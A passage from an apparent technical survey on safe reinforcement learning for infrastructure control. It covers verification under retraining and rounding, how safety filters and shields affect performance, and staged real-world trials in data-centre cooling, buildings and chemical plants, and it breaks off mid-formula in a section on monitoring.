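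On a power grid, this approach could avoid many of the slow N−1 checks described in the section on filters. It would reduce the average computing time but not necessarily the worst case. The unproven regions are likely to lie near the grid's limits, where the controller has the least time to wait. The filter would also have to run whenever an input falls outside the region the engineers verified, for example during a record load.

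Skipping the filter is safe only if the verifier has shown that the policy's action keeps the plant in the safe set, not merely within its limits for one more step.

### Retraining and rounding

Retraining changes the weights, but the old proof sometimes leaves enough margin to cover the change. Suppose retraining alters each of the four input weights in the small network by at most 0.1. Each neuron's input then changes by at most 0.2, and the output by at most 0.4. If engineers have proved the exact maximum of 2, the new output is at most 2.4, still below the limit of 3. If they have proved only the bound of 3, they have no margin left and must verify the network again. In deep networks, the estimated change can multiply from layer to layer and soon exceed the margin.

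Each training step changes the network's weights only slightly, so Wu and colleagues reuse information from earlier verification runs rather than starting each proof from scratch. In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) use verification results to decide where to collect more training data for a network that predicts the stability margin of a proposed wind-power hub in the North Sea.

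A new proof can also fail even if the new policy performs better in every test. The operator then has to keep the old policy or rely on a filter. A policy that keeps learning in operation changes too often for a proof that takes two hours, so it needs a filter or a structural guarantee.

Small industrial controllers often store numbers with fewer digits, so converting a network to run on one also changes its weights. If the conversion changes each input weight in the small network by up to 0.01, its maximum output could rise from 2 to as much as 2.04. The network would still meet a limit of 3, but it could exceed a limit of 2.02.

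Even with identical weights, a network's output can vary because the computer rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that broke properties an exact verifier had claimed to prove, because the verifier had not accounted for rounding.

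Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter limit, with a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error. The verifier also has to round its upper bounds up and its lower bounds down. If a network's weights are converted to low precision, it is safest to verify the converted network using the same arithmetic as the device that will run it.

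## Measuring how much performance the guarantee costs

Every kind of guarantee can reduce performance. A filter blocks some profitable actions, a monotone policy cannot use a forecast, and an operator may have to keep an old network because the verifier cannot prove that a better one is safe. To reduce the loss, engineers need to know how much of it comes from the safety limit, how much from the method of proof and how much from training.

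### Splitting the loss

Let $J_{\text{free}}$ be the highest return of any policy that ignores the limit, and $J_{\text{safe}}$ the highest return of any policy that always respects it. $J_{\text{filter}}$ is the highest return possible through the filter that the engineers actually use, and $J_{\text{trained}}$ is what training reached. Then

$$J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{trained}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{price of the requirement}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{safe}} - J_{\text{filter}})}_{\text{conservatism}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{filter}} - J_{\text{trained}})}_{\text{learning loss}}.$$

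None of these differences can be negative if the filter is sound, because every filtered policy is safe and $J_{\text{free}}$ is the maximum over all policies, including the safe ones. For a restricted or verified policy, $J_{\text{filter}}$ is the highest return among the policies the method can certify.

With made-up numbers for the cooling tank, where the return is minus the electricity bill, the breakdown could look like this.

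| Controller | Electricity bill per day |
|---|---|
| Best policy that ignores the 1-metre limit | €100 |
| Best safe policy | €108 |
| Best policy through the 1.6-metre filter | €112 |
| Learned policy after training through the filter | €118 |

The requirement costs €8 a day, conservatism €4 and incomplete learning €6. More training or a better algorithm can recover some of the €6. A filter that predicts the outflow, instead of always assuming the worst case, can recover some of the €4. Only a different limit or a change to the plant, such as a larger tank, can reduce the €8.

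Whether a safety requirement makes a performance loss unavoidable, or the loss comes from conservatism, depends on what a controller could know. In the railway example, a weaker braking guarantee cut theoretical throughput by a quarter. If the rails can become slippery without warning, that loss is unavoidable because every safe policy has to allow for slippery rails. The loss comes from conservatism if a sensor could show that the rails are dry.

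Many studies train one policy with a filter and one without, then compare their returns. The difference includes the price of the requirement and the conservatism, but also any change in the learning loss. Suppose that training without the filter had only brought the cost down to €121 a day. The filtered policy would then appear to save €3 a day, even though the filter rules out the cheapest schedules. This is because the filter would have reduced the learning loss by €15, from €21 to €6, while the requirement and conservatism added only €12.

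### Which baselines measure which part

For a small plant, a computer can calculate the first three returns exactly by solving the Markov decision process once with all actions, once with only the safe ones, and once with only those the filter permits. The tank's state has few enough variables for this, but a power grid's has too many.

For larger plants, a well-tuned model-predictive controller is the most useful baseline. At each step it uses a model and forecasts to plan some hours ahead, sends the first action to the plant and then plans again. It resembles the predictive safety filter, but minimises the bill instead of the distance from the policy's proposed action. For a fair comparison, it needs the same limits, measurements and forecasts as the learned policy. It also needs a long enough planning horizon to move pumping from the evening to the night, for example, which a controller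 that plans only two hours ahead cannot do.

Suppose such a controller keeps the tank within its limit at a cost of €115 a day. The best safe policy must cost €115 or less, so conservatism and learning loss together account for at least €3 of the learned policy's €118. An optimiser that knows the whole day's prices and outflows in advance gives an upper bound on the two losses. If its cheapest safe schedule costs €105, no real controller can stay within the limit for less, so the losses total at most €13. The true total in the example is €10.

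The existing hand-tuned rule is also worth including, because the operator wants to know the saving compared with current practice. But beating this rule is a weak test of the learned policy. If the rule costs €125 a day, the learned policy saves €7 a day, but a reader given only that figure would not know that the model-predictive controller saves €10.

The number of times the filter intervenes doesn't measure how much performance is lost. A policy that always keeps the tank nearly full never triggers the filter, but it uses a lot of expensive electricity.

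### Why training through a perfect filter loses nothing in the limit

Researchers have long suspected that a safety filter hinders learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that support this view, including Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) and Koller and colleagues (2019). Others found that a policy unaware of its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, so that the plant oscillates between the policy's commands and the filter's. Oh and colleagues prove that such losses can be avoided in principle.

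Their theorem concerns a perfect filter $\phi$, which changes an action only when it has to. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contain every action that is certain to keep the plant in its largest safe set. The filter must satisfy two conditions:

$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \text{ for every proposal } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the plant. In state $s$, the algorithm proposes an action $a$, the plant receives $\phi(s,a)$, and the reward depends on the action received. The theorem has three parts. First, if training starts in the safe set, every state during training is safe. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process. Third, if the learned policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered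 process, then the policy run through the same filter has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

The proof of the last part compares two equations. In the filtered process, the best achievable value of a state satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big] \Big\}.$$

As the proposal $a$ runs through all actions, the corrected action $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones. The maximum is therefore the same as

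$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big] \Big\},$$

which is the equation for the best safe policy. Inserting any two guesses for $V$ on the right-hand side shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the equation has only one bounded solution. The two best returns must then be equal.

For the tank, suppose speeds from 40% to 100% are safe. The policy can propose any speed from 0% to 100%, and the filter changes each proposal below 40% to a safe speed, by either projection or replacement. The policy can still choose any safe speed, including the best one. Adding a penalty for each intervention, which helped in the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, doesn't change the optimum either, because the policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the corrected speed itself.

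A perfect filter loses no performance to conservatism, and the learning loss goes to zero if the algorithm converges to the best safe policy. The loss from the safety requirement itself remains, because the theorem compares the learned policy with the best safe policy rather than the best policy overall.

### How far the assumptions hold for infrastructure

A perfect filter needs the largest safe set. The classical methods for computing that set work only up to about six state variables, so a filter for a grid will have to use a smaller one. The same proof applies to the smaller set, but it shows only that training can approach $J_{\text{filter}}$. Training does not remove the filter's conservatism, so Oh and colleagues recommend using the most permissive filter available.

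The definition of a safe action covers every outcome with any chance of occurring. If a model describes the wind with a normal distribution, arbitrarily strong gusts are possible, and for most plants no action is then safe. Engineers have to bound the disturbance first, so they again have to justify the bound.

Requiring that failure be impossible can also reduce performance. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, give a small example with a limit of 0.5 on expected cost. The best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and has an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of exactly 0.5. A hard shield would block one of these actions completely and so rule out this policy, which would sacrifice reward unnecessarily if the limit were on battery wear.

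The plant, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. Daily price cycles are allowed if the state includes the time of day. Wear that no sensor measures breaks the assumption, and so does a shield that updates its bounds during operation, unless the state also includes those bounds.

The convergence result also depends on the algorithm. Oh and colleagues give Q-learning with a table as one example, but there are no general guarantees for the deep networks that most controllers use. The algorithm must also keep trying enough different actions in the filtered process. If a policy almost always proposes pump speeds below 40% and the filter replaces each of them with 100%, the algorithm learns little about the speeds in between. The theorem also doesn't limit how long training takes, so a filter may still slow learning.

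### Experiments with a car that can stop

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, both with a simulated two-wheel-drive car inside a square wall. In one, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars. In the other, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. The observations had 72 and 40 dimensions, far too many to compute the safe set exactly.

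They therefore trained a fallback policy and a value function that estimates how close the car will come to failure, and built two filters from these. The value filter overrides the task policy when the value function classifies the situation as unsafe. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car slows almost to a stop without a violation.

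In both tasks, the rollout filter had no violations over five training runs. The value filter had some, because the value function contains errors, but it had fewer than either of the two baselines without a filter. One baseline was SAC, the learning algorithm also used in the filtered runs, with each episode ending at a violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected cost within a budget.

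On the goal task, returns were nearly the same with either filter and with ordinary SAC. CPO's return was much lower after the 100,000 steps each method was given, but it eventually caught up. On the circle task, the rollout filter led to faster learning than the value filter or ordinary SAC, and to a clearly higher return after 150,000 steps. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving faster brings the car closer to the wall, so a filter that prevents crashes lets the algorithm use more of its training for useful laps.

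A filter cannot raise the best possible return, so the higher return on the circle task must come from a smaller learning loss. The safety requirement probably barely lowered the best possible return in either task, because the circle lies inside the wall and a car that hits a pillar doesn't reach the goal any sooner. The experiments therefore show that a filter need not hinder learning, but they don't measure how much return is lost when the most profitable operation lies beyond a safety limit.

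They also don't test the theorem directly, because neither filter was perfect. The value filter let some unsafe actions through, and the rollout filter can block a safe action if the learned fallback policy fails to stop the car in time when a better policy would have stopped it.

The rollout filter is sound because a stopped car, like a stopped train, stays safe. A simulation of limited length can therefore prove that an action is safe indefinitely. A power grid has no equivalent resting state. In this benchmark, the filter also had an exact simulator of the system it was protecting, which a filter on a real plant would not have.

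### Adding the shield before or after training

Operators may prefer to train a policy freely and add a shield just before deployment. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, by Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), compares this with training through the shield from the start. (They call the two arrangements post-shielding and pre-shielding, terms that Könighofer and colleagues use for overwriting actions and masking them.)

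They build their shield by deleting states as described earlier, treating each cell of a continuous state space as one state. Computing every possible transition rigorously is slow or impossible for many plants, so they simulate each action from a few evenly spaced points in each cell. If the plant behaves randomly, they also sample the random values, or use the worst one if they know it.

For a test problem in which the controller must keep a ball bouncing, finding the transitions took 41 hours with a rigorous tool and 19 minutes with sampling. But sampling can miss a transition, so a shield built this way has no hard guarantee. With only two sample points per dimension and coarse cells, the shield for the ball allowed an unsafe run.

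Brorholt and colleagues tested the other shields with a controller that chose actions at random for a million runs, because a trained policy might rarely choose actions that the shield has to block. Shields with enough sample points had no violations, which implies with 99% confidence that the probability of a violation is below about 1 in 200,000 per run. If a run lasts two minutes, a year of continuous operation contains about 263,000 runs, so this bound still allows for about one violation a year.

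Two of the five cases are industrial. A DC-DC converter has to raise 10 volts to 15 and stay within 0.5 volts of that target, with as little switching as possible. An oil pump has to keep the volume in an accumulator between two limits while consumption varies. Keeping the volume lower reduces wear. Computing a shield took up to 79 minutes for the converter and up to 5 hours and 23 minutes for the pump.

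The converter also shows that more samples do not always produce a usable shield. With the coarsest cells, two points per dimension gave a shield that passed the million-run test. With three or four points, the algorithm found more transitions and classified the starting state as unsafe, a problem that finer cells solved.

For each case, policies were trained with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for a violation. The training was repeated ten times, and each policy was tested on 1,000 runs. Policies with no shield and a low penalty had the lowest costs but broke the limits. Higher penalties reduced violations but did not rule them out. Policies trained with a shield outperformed those given one only after training, including in the industrial cases.

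The numerical comparison uses a cruise control task, in which a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. When the shield blocks an action, several safe ones may remain, and the table includes four ways of choosing among them.

| Arrangement | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Shield added after training, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Shield added after training, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
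| Shield added after training, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Shield added after training, policy's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Shield active during training | 6,912 | – |

All five arrangements use the same shield, so they have the same $J_{\text{filter}}$. The policy trained through the shield achieved a cost of 6,912, so at least 3,856 of the best late-shielded version's cost is learning loss. The policy in the late-shielded versions had learned to drive in ways that the shield then prevented, and choosing the replacement actions more cleverly recovered little of the loss. The late-shielded version with the lowest cost also had the most interventions, which is another reason not to measure performance by the number of interventions.

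### Learning with gradients that pass through the filter

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate from samples how a change in the policy would affect the return. A differentiable simulator allows the algorithm to calculate this effect directly with the chain rule. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to policies with a filter, which means that the calculation has to pass through the filter as well:

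$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial a_{\text{safe}}}\,\frac{\partial a_{\text{safe}}}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the corrected one, and the first factor includes the effect on the next state. With projection, the action aliasing described earlier makes the second factor zero in some directions, so the algorithm can get stuck. Walter and colleagues counter this with a squared-distance penalty similar to that of Markgraf and colleagues.

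The ray mask, which pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set, keeps a gradient but weakens it. If safe pump speeds run from 40% to 100%, the centre is 70%. The mask compresses proposals from 0% to 70% into speeds from 40% to 70%, so a one-point change in a proposal in that range moves the pump speed by only 0.43 points.

The experiments compared a gradient-based algorithm, SHAC, with the sampling-based PPO and SAC on two balancing tasks and a household energy system. The energy controller runs a battery and a heat pump. It must keep the battery's charge and the room temperature within limits while reducing electricity costs and keeping the room comfortable. The table gives the average return (higher is better) for the unmodified filters.

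| Task | Algorithm | No filter | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Household energy | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |
| Household energy | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
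| Household energy | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |

Adding a filter raised the return in 10 of the 18 comparisons and lowered it in 6. The same ray mask gave the best result on the household task with SAC and the worst with PPO. The effect of a filter therefore depends heavily on the algorithm, and a single pair of training runs is weak evidence of how much the guarantee itself reduces performance.

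The best household return was −2,739 without a filter and −1,843 with one, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The averages also exclude runs that never converged, including two of the ten PPO runs without a filter and three of the ten with projection. Walter and colleagues tuned the algorithms only for training without a filter, which probably put the filtered runs at a disadvantage.

Filtering lowered SHAC's return most clearly on the quadrotor task. Adding the distance penalty brought the return with projection back to about the level of unfiltered training, so the loss on this task came from the missing gradient rather than from the safety limit.

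### Reducing conservatism with more data

If the plant's transition probabilities are uncertain, a shield must assume the worst values consistent with the data. More data narrows the range of possible values, so the shield permits more actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), measures how this affects the reward.

It builds on the probabilistic shield for known models by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. There, the policy tracks a risk level, the highest probability of failure it may still incur, and chooses how to divide it among the possible next states. Suppose the level is 4% and an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. The policy may assign 8% to A and nothing to B, because the average is still 4%, provided that each state can be kept within its assigned risk. This lets the policy reserve risk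 for situations where taking it improves performance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best safe policy remains available up to a small numerical error. Their result is similar to the later theorem of Oh and colleagues, but it covers requirements that allow some risk.

The robust version replaces each known probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. Suppose the model has 1,000 transition probabilities, and all their intervals must contain the true values with an overall confidence of 95%. If an action has never led to a fault, the interval for its fault probability extends to about 10% after 100 trials and about 0.1% after 10,000. If the requirement allows a total risk of 5%, the shield would have to restrict the action severely after 100 trials but could usually allow it after 10,000.

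Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid of cells with bombs, and the game Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the reward was low and the policies were much safer than required, and in one version of Pacman no shield could meet the requirement. With more samples, the reward approached that of a shield with a perfect model. A shield that used the estimated probabilities directly often earned more reward with little data but frequently missed the safety requirement.

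These are small tasks with three training runs each, and each evaluation checked the requirement on only 15 episodes, so the measured safety rates are rough. Collecting enough samples would also be a problem for a real plant. The grid of cells has 225 states and five actions, so 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action make 22.5 million, which would take about 640 years to collect at one decision every 15 minutes. Engineers would have to use a simulator, whose errors the intervals don't cover, or use physical knowledge to narrow the ranges.

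The paper also bounds the remaining loss in return. For discounted rewards, the bound as a share of the full range of possible returns is

$$\varepsilon_\beta + \gamma^T + \frac{T\eta + \Delta}{\kappa + T\eta + \Delta},$$

with the number of steps $T$ chosen to make the sum as small as possible. The term $\varepsilon_\beta$ comes from computing the lowest achievable risk only approximately. The largest error in the learned transition probabilities is $\eta$, and $\Delta$ is the resulting error in the lowest achievable risk. The slack $\kappa$ is how far some known policy stays below the permitted risk. The term $\gamma^T$ arises because the proof switches to a very cautious policy after $T$ steps.

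If $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, and $\varepsilon_\beta$ and $\Delta$ are negligible, the smallest value of the bound is about 41% of the range. If $\eta$ is a hundred times smaller, it is about 1.4%. Statistical errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so reaching even the larger $\eta$ may take about a hundred million samples per action in each state. The bound shows where the loss comes from, but the experiments give a more realistic idea of its size.

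### The measured losses side by side

The table below combines these results with those from earlier sections for the adaptive train shield of Feng, Zhu and colleagues and the monotone voltage policy of Feng, Shi and colleagues. The tasks use different units and rewards, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| Task | Measure | Reference | Result with the method | What the difference contains |
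|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaching a goal | Return, higher is better | Ordinary SAC | About the same with either filter | Mostly learning loss |
| Car driving in a circle | Return, higher is better | Ordinary SAC | Higher with the rollout filter | Mostly learning loss |
| Household battery and heat pump | Return of the best algorithm, higher is better | −2,739 without a filter | −1,843 with a filter | All three parts |
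| Train on a known hill route | Return, higher is better | 8.3 without a shield | 5.5 with fixed bounds, 7.0 with adaptive bounds | All three parts; from 5.5 to 7.0, mostly conservatism |
| Voltage control, 123 buses, one phase | Steps to recover, lower is better | 29.1 without the restriction, excluding the 63% of runs that failed | 32.4 | Restriction of the policy and learning loss |
| Cruise control | Cost, lower is better | 11,371 with the shield added after training | 6,912 with the shield active during training | Learning loss only |

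None of these comparisons includes the best safe policy, so they can't completely separate the three parts. Among the infrastructure studies, the train study comes closest because it changes the shield's bounds while keeping the task the same. Adding a perfect-information optimiser and a model-predictive controller to such a study would take little work, since the simulator and the limits already exist.

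### Computing and engineering

A guarantee also increases computing time. In the car experiments, training the fallback policy for the filters took two million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as training for the task. The violation counts exclude this phase, which took place in a simulator where crashes do no harm. In the pendulum task, projection made training take 4.5 to 5.1 times as long and the ray mask 7.5 to 9.9 times, because the filter solved optimisation problems at every step. The adaptive train shield mostly evaluates formulas that engineers have already proved, and it added at most 15%.

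Slow training matters less than a filter that runs slowly in operation. One filter can also serve several policies. Oh and colleagues note that engineers can reuse a filter for any number of tasks if the plant and its limits stay the same.

The largest expense may be the engineers' time to build the model, justify its bounds and maintain both as the plant changes. In the tank example, the learned policy saves €7 a day compared with the hand-tuned rule, or about €2,600 a year. If the modelling and proofs cost €100,000, the savings from one tank would take 39 years to cover the expense, while a company with 50 identical tanks would recover the money in about nine months. But the same model could support the model-predictive controller, which saves €10 a day, so the learned policy would be the better investment only if its learning loss fell by more than €3 a day.

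## Trials, operation and monitoring on real plants

Savings estimates and safety proofs both depend on a model of the plant, and engineers can only confirm that model by checking it against the real plant. They therefore give a learned controller authority in stages, and keep checking the model's assumptions after the controller has taken over.

### From simulation to limited control

Trials usually have five stages. The controller starts in simulation, then moves to hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real control computer runs against a simulated plant in real time. The third stage is parallel running, also called shadow mode, in which the controller reads live data but its commands are not carried out. It then advises operators, and finally controls the plant within a narrow range. The criteria in the table are examples for the cooling tank.

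| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Mistakes in the reward, the filter or the written requirement | Errors in the plant model | No violation in thousands of simulated days that include pump failures and wrong readings within the stated conditions |
| Hardware in the loop | Late commands, rounding, lost messages, wrong units | Errors in the plant model | Every command meets its deadline, and the backup takes over when someone unplugs the network cable |
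| Parallel running | Faulty sensors, conditions missing from training | The plant's response to the new policy's actions | Every recorded fall in level stays within the bound used in the proof, in summer and in winter |
| Advice to operators | Limits that nobody wrote down, the plant's response to new actions | What happens when nobody reviews the actions | For a month, operators reject no suggestion for a safety reason that the requirement omits |
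| Limited closed-loop control | The policy's effect on its own later inputs, real savings | Rare events | Each widening of the range follows a set period without unexplained interventions and a successful test of the return to the old controller |

The simulator should not use the same equations as the proof, because a mistake in shared equations would go unnoticed in both.

Timing problems can stop an otherwise sound design. Project Bluebird, run by the UK air traffic service NATS with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing AI agents to direct aircraft. The agents failed their first assessed trial. CANSO, the trade association for air navigation services, attributes the failure to a lack of processing power rather than a flaw in the agents' method. Aerospace America reports that the project tested first on historical flight records and planned live trials for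 2026. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* describes the planned shadow trials, in which agents work on live traffic data and researchers compare their decisions with those of human controllers.

Parallel running cannot show how the plant responds to actions that the existing controller never takes. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) had the same problem with recorded data in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Their records covered less than a year and came from a rule-based controller that kept many settings constant. Neural networks trained on these records predicted the plant's behaviour well without using the settings, so they were useless for choosing new ones. Training only on data from the team's own controller gave better results, although they had about ten times as much data from the old one.

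### Cooling data centres and commercial buildings

In 2016, DeepMind and Google introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40% in those cooling systems. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and that the companies then gave the system direct control.

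Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible settings would affect the data centre's energy use. The software discards actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, then chooses the best remaining combination that satisfies its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen action against local limits. If the software breaks a constraint, the system moves smoothly to a neutral state, and operators can return to the ordinary rules at any time.

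Gamble and Gao report that when direct control began, efficiency was 12% better than in the past, and that nine months later it was about 30% better. These are company figures, and the comparison with past performance may also reflect other changes at the data centres. They add that they gave up some savings by keeping the system within a narrow operating range. It is unclear whether the system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source that rules out predictive control, though Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to it.

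Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, give much more detail about two later trials. One controlled the chillers of a university campus, and the other those of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measured quantities with limits. The software kept a combination only if, for every such quantity,

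$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ was 1. Even if $\sigma$ correctly described a normally distributed error, an action that just passed this test would break the limit 16% of the time. The ten networks also learned from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee limits on future measurements, and the building managers accepted small violations.

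The software also had to respect 59 limits on the settings themselves, which it could guarantee by discarding any combination that broke one. For example, it could never set a chiller below 40°F or above 52°F. This guarantees that the command stays within its limits, but not that the resulting water temperature does. In one of the trials, the measured quantities stayed within their limits most of the time, about as often as under the old rules.

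The building's control system ran its own safety checks and could alter any action. It switched back to the old rules if a violation exceeded a tolerance or if the software found no permitted action, and only a person could turn the learned controller back on. Switching back after a violation is acceptable if a building only gets slightly too warm, but a reactor would need a backup controller that takes over while the plant is still in its safe set.

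Writing down the limits took much of the work. Facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to express all their limits as formulas. Some limits conflicted and left no permitted action. Others were stricter than necessary, which the engineers noticed when the old controller took actions forbidden to the new one.

To measure savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the two controllers for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each change and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Alternating the controllers gives a much stronger comparison than using past performance, especially since engineers had tuned the old rules beforehand. But savings were smaller in hot weather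 and at high load, and neither trial lasted a full year, so annual savings could differ.

### Chemical and gas plants

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, gave a learned policy direct control of two valves at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi now owned by ENEOS Materials. The valves regulate the liquid level and the use of waste heat in a distillation column. Operators had been adjusting them by hand because conventional controllers could not compensate for changes in the weather.

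Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes introducing the algorithm in three steps. It first learned on a simulator. Operators then entered its proposed valve settings by hand, which let them correct the policy using their own knowledge. Finally, it controlled the plant directly for 35 days in early 2022. During that time, operators phoned their managers several times to ask whether they could switch it off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not expected. The plant has separate safety instrumentation, and staff can return to the normal control system.

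After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller. The company claims that the controller used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did, and that no problems occurred. In the 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says the same model could remain in use after the shutdown and presents this as evidence of robustness, but in its other account of the trial, a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If the model changed, the year of operation is weaker evidence that one policy can handle a modified plant.

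As with simulated test runs, a trial without problems only puts an upper limit on how often problems occur. If they occur independently at a constant rate, 35 days without one show with 95% confidence that they occur no more than once every 12 days on average. A full year without one lowers that limit to once every four months. Showing by trial alone that violations happen less than once in ten years would take 30 years without a violation.

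In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Several coordinated agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with an amine solvent. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's control system to use its safety functions. The company described its savings figures as initial results and said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

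Every savings figure in this table comes from companies that built or used the controller.

| Plant | Time under learned control | Authority | Reported savings | Main safeguards | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Nine months of published results | Direct control of cooling | 12%, later about 30% | Two checks on each action, return to rules, human override | None reported |
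| Campus and mixed-use building | Three months each, on alternate days | Set-points and equipment on or off | 9% and 13% of energy | Limits on commands, return to rules, operator's switch | None reported; command limits hold by construction |
| ENEOS Materials | 35 days, then most of a year before adoption | Two valves, directly | 40% of steam | Separate safety instrumentation, return to normal control | None reported |
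| Aramco, Fadhili | Not stated | Several agents, directly | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power | Safety functions of the existing control system | None reported |

These learned controllers have run industrial equipment for months and saved energy. Their safety depends on conventional protection, limited authority and human supervision. None of the accounts describes a computed safe set or a closed-loop proof.

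### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET, an EU research project running from October 2023 to March 2027, covers power grids, railways and air traffic control. Fully automatic control is one of its research goals, but its tools so far give operators recommendations, and its tests take place in simulators. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, lists 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures. Some of the software agents in these tests simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the researchers measure how well the system recovers.

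*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation by the project's coordinator, gives more detail on the grid software. Operators can adopt the software's suggestions, but remain accountable for the decisions. An alarm is meant to predict when an agent is about to fail, so that an operator has time to take over, but it could still miss some failures. In February 2026, Bessa planned to bring the components together in April on a virtual machine at RTE, the French transmission operator. This would test whether they work together on RTE's computers, without giving them control of the grid.

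### Signs that an assumption is failing

A change in the plant can break one of the proof's assumptions without causing any visible problem at first. Operators can watch for this in several ways.

An increase in interventions means the policy is proposing unsafe actions more often, perhaps because the plant has changed or is operating in conditions that the policy's training did not cover. Suppose the tank's filter intervened twice a day on average during the trials. If interventions were independent, a day with eight or more would occur about once in two and a half years. In practice they cluster, so it is better to count each cluster as one episode. The filter still protects the tank, so the policy can continue within a narrower range while engineers look for the cause. A sudden drop to zero also needs checking, because a disconnected filter reports no interventions.

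A plant can move closer to its safety limit without violating it. Operators should record the smallest distance to the limit in each period, since an average hides short dips. In the tank's proof, the level reaches 1 metre only if the outflow is at its maximum for two intervals in a row. If the monthly low falls from 1.35 metres to 1.25 and then 1.15, either the policy is keeping the tank emptier or the circuit is drawing more water. Raising the 1.6-metre threshold gives operators more time to find out which.

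The mismatch between model and plant tests the proof's assumptions most directly. Justified Speculative Control checks after each step whether the model allows the observed transition, but a gradual change can go on for months before it fails that check. A running total gives an earlier warning. If $d_t$ is how much further the tank's level fell than the model predicted, engineers can compute

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + d_t - k),$$

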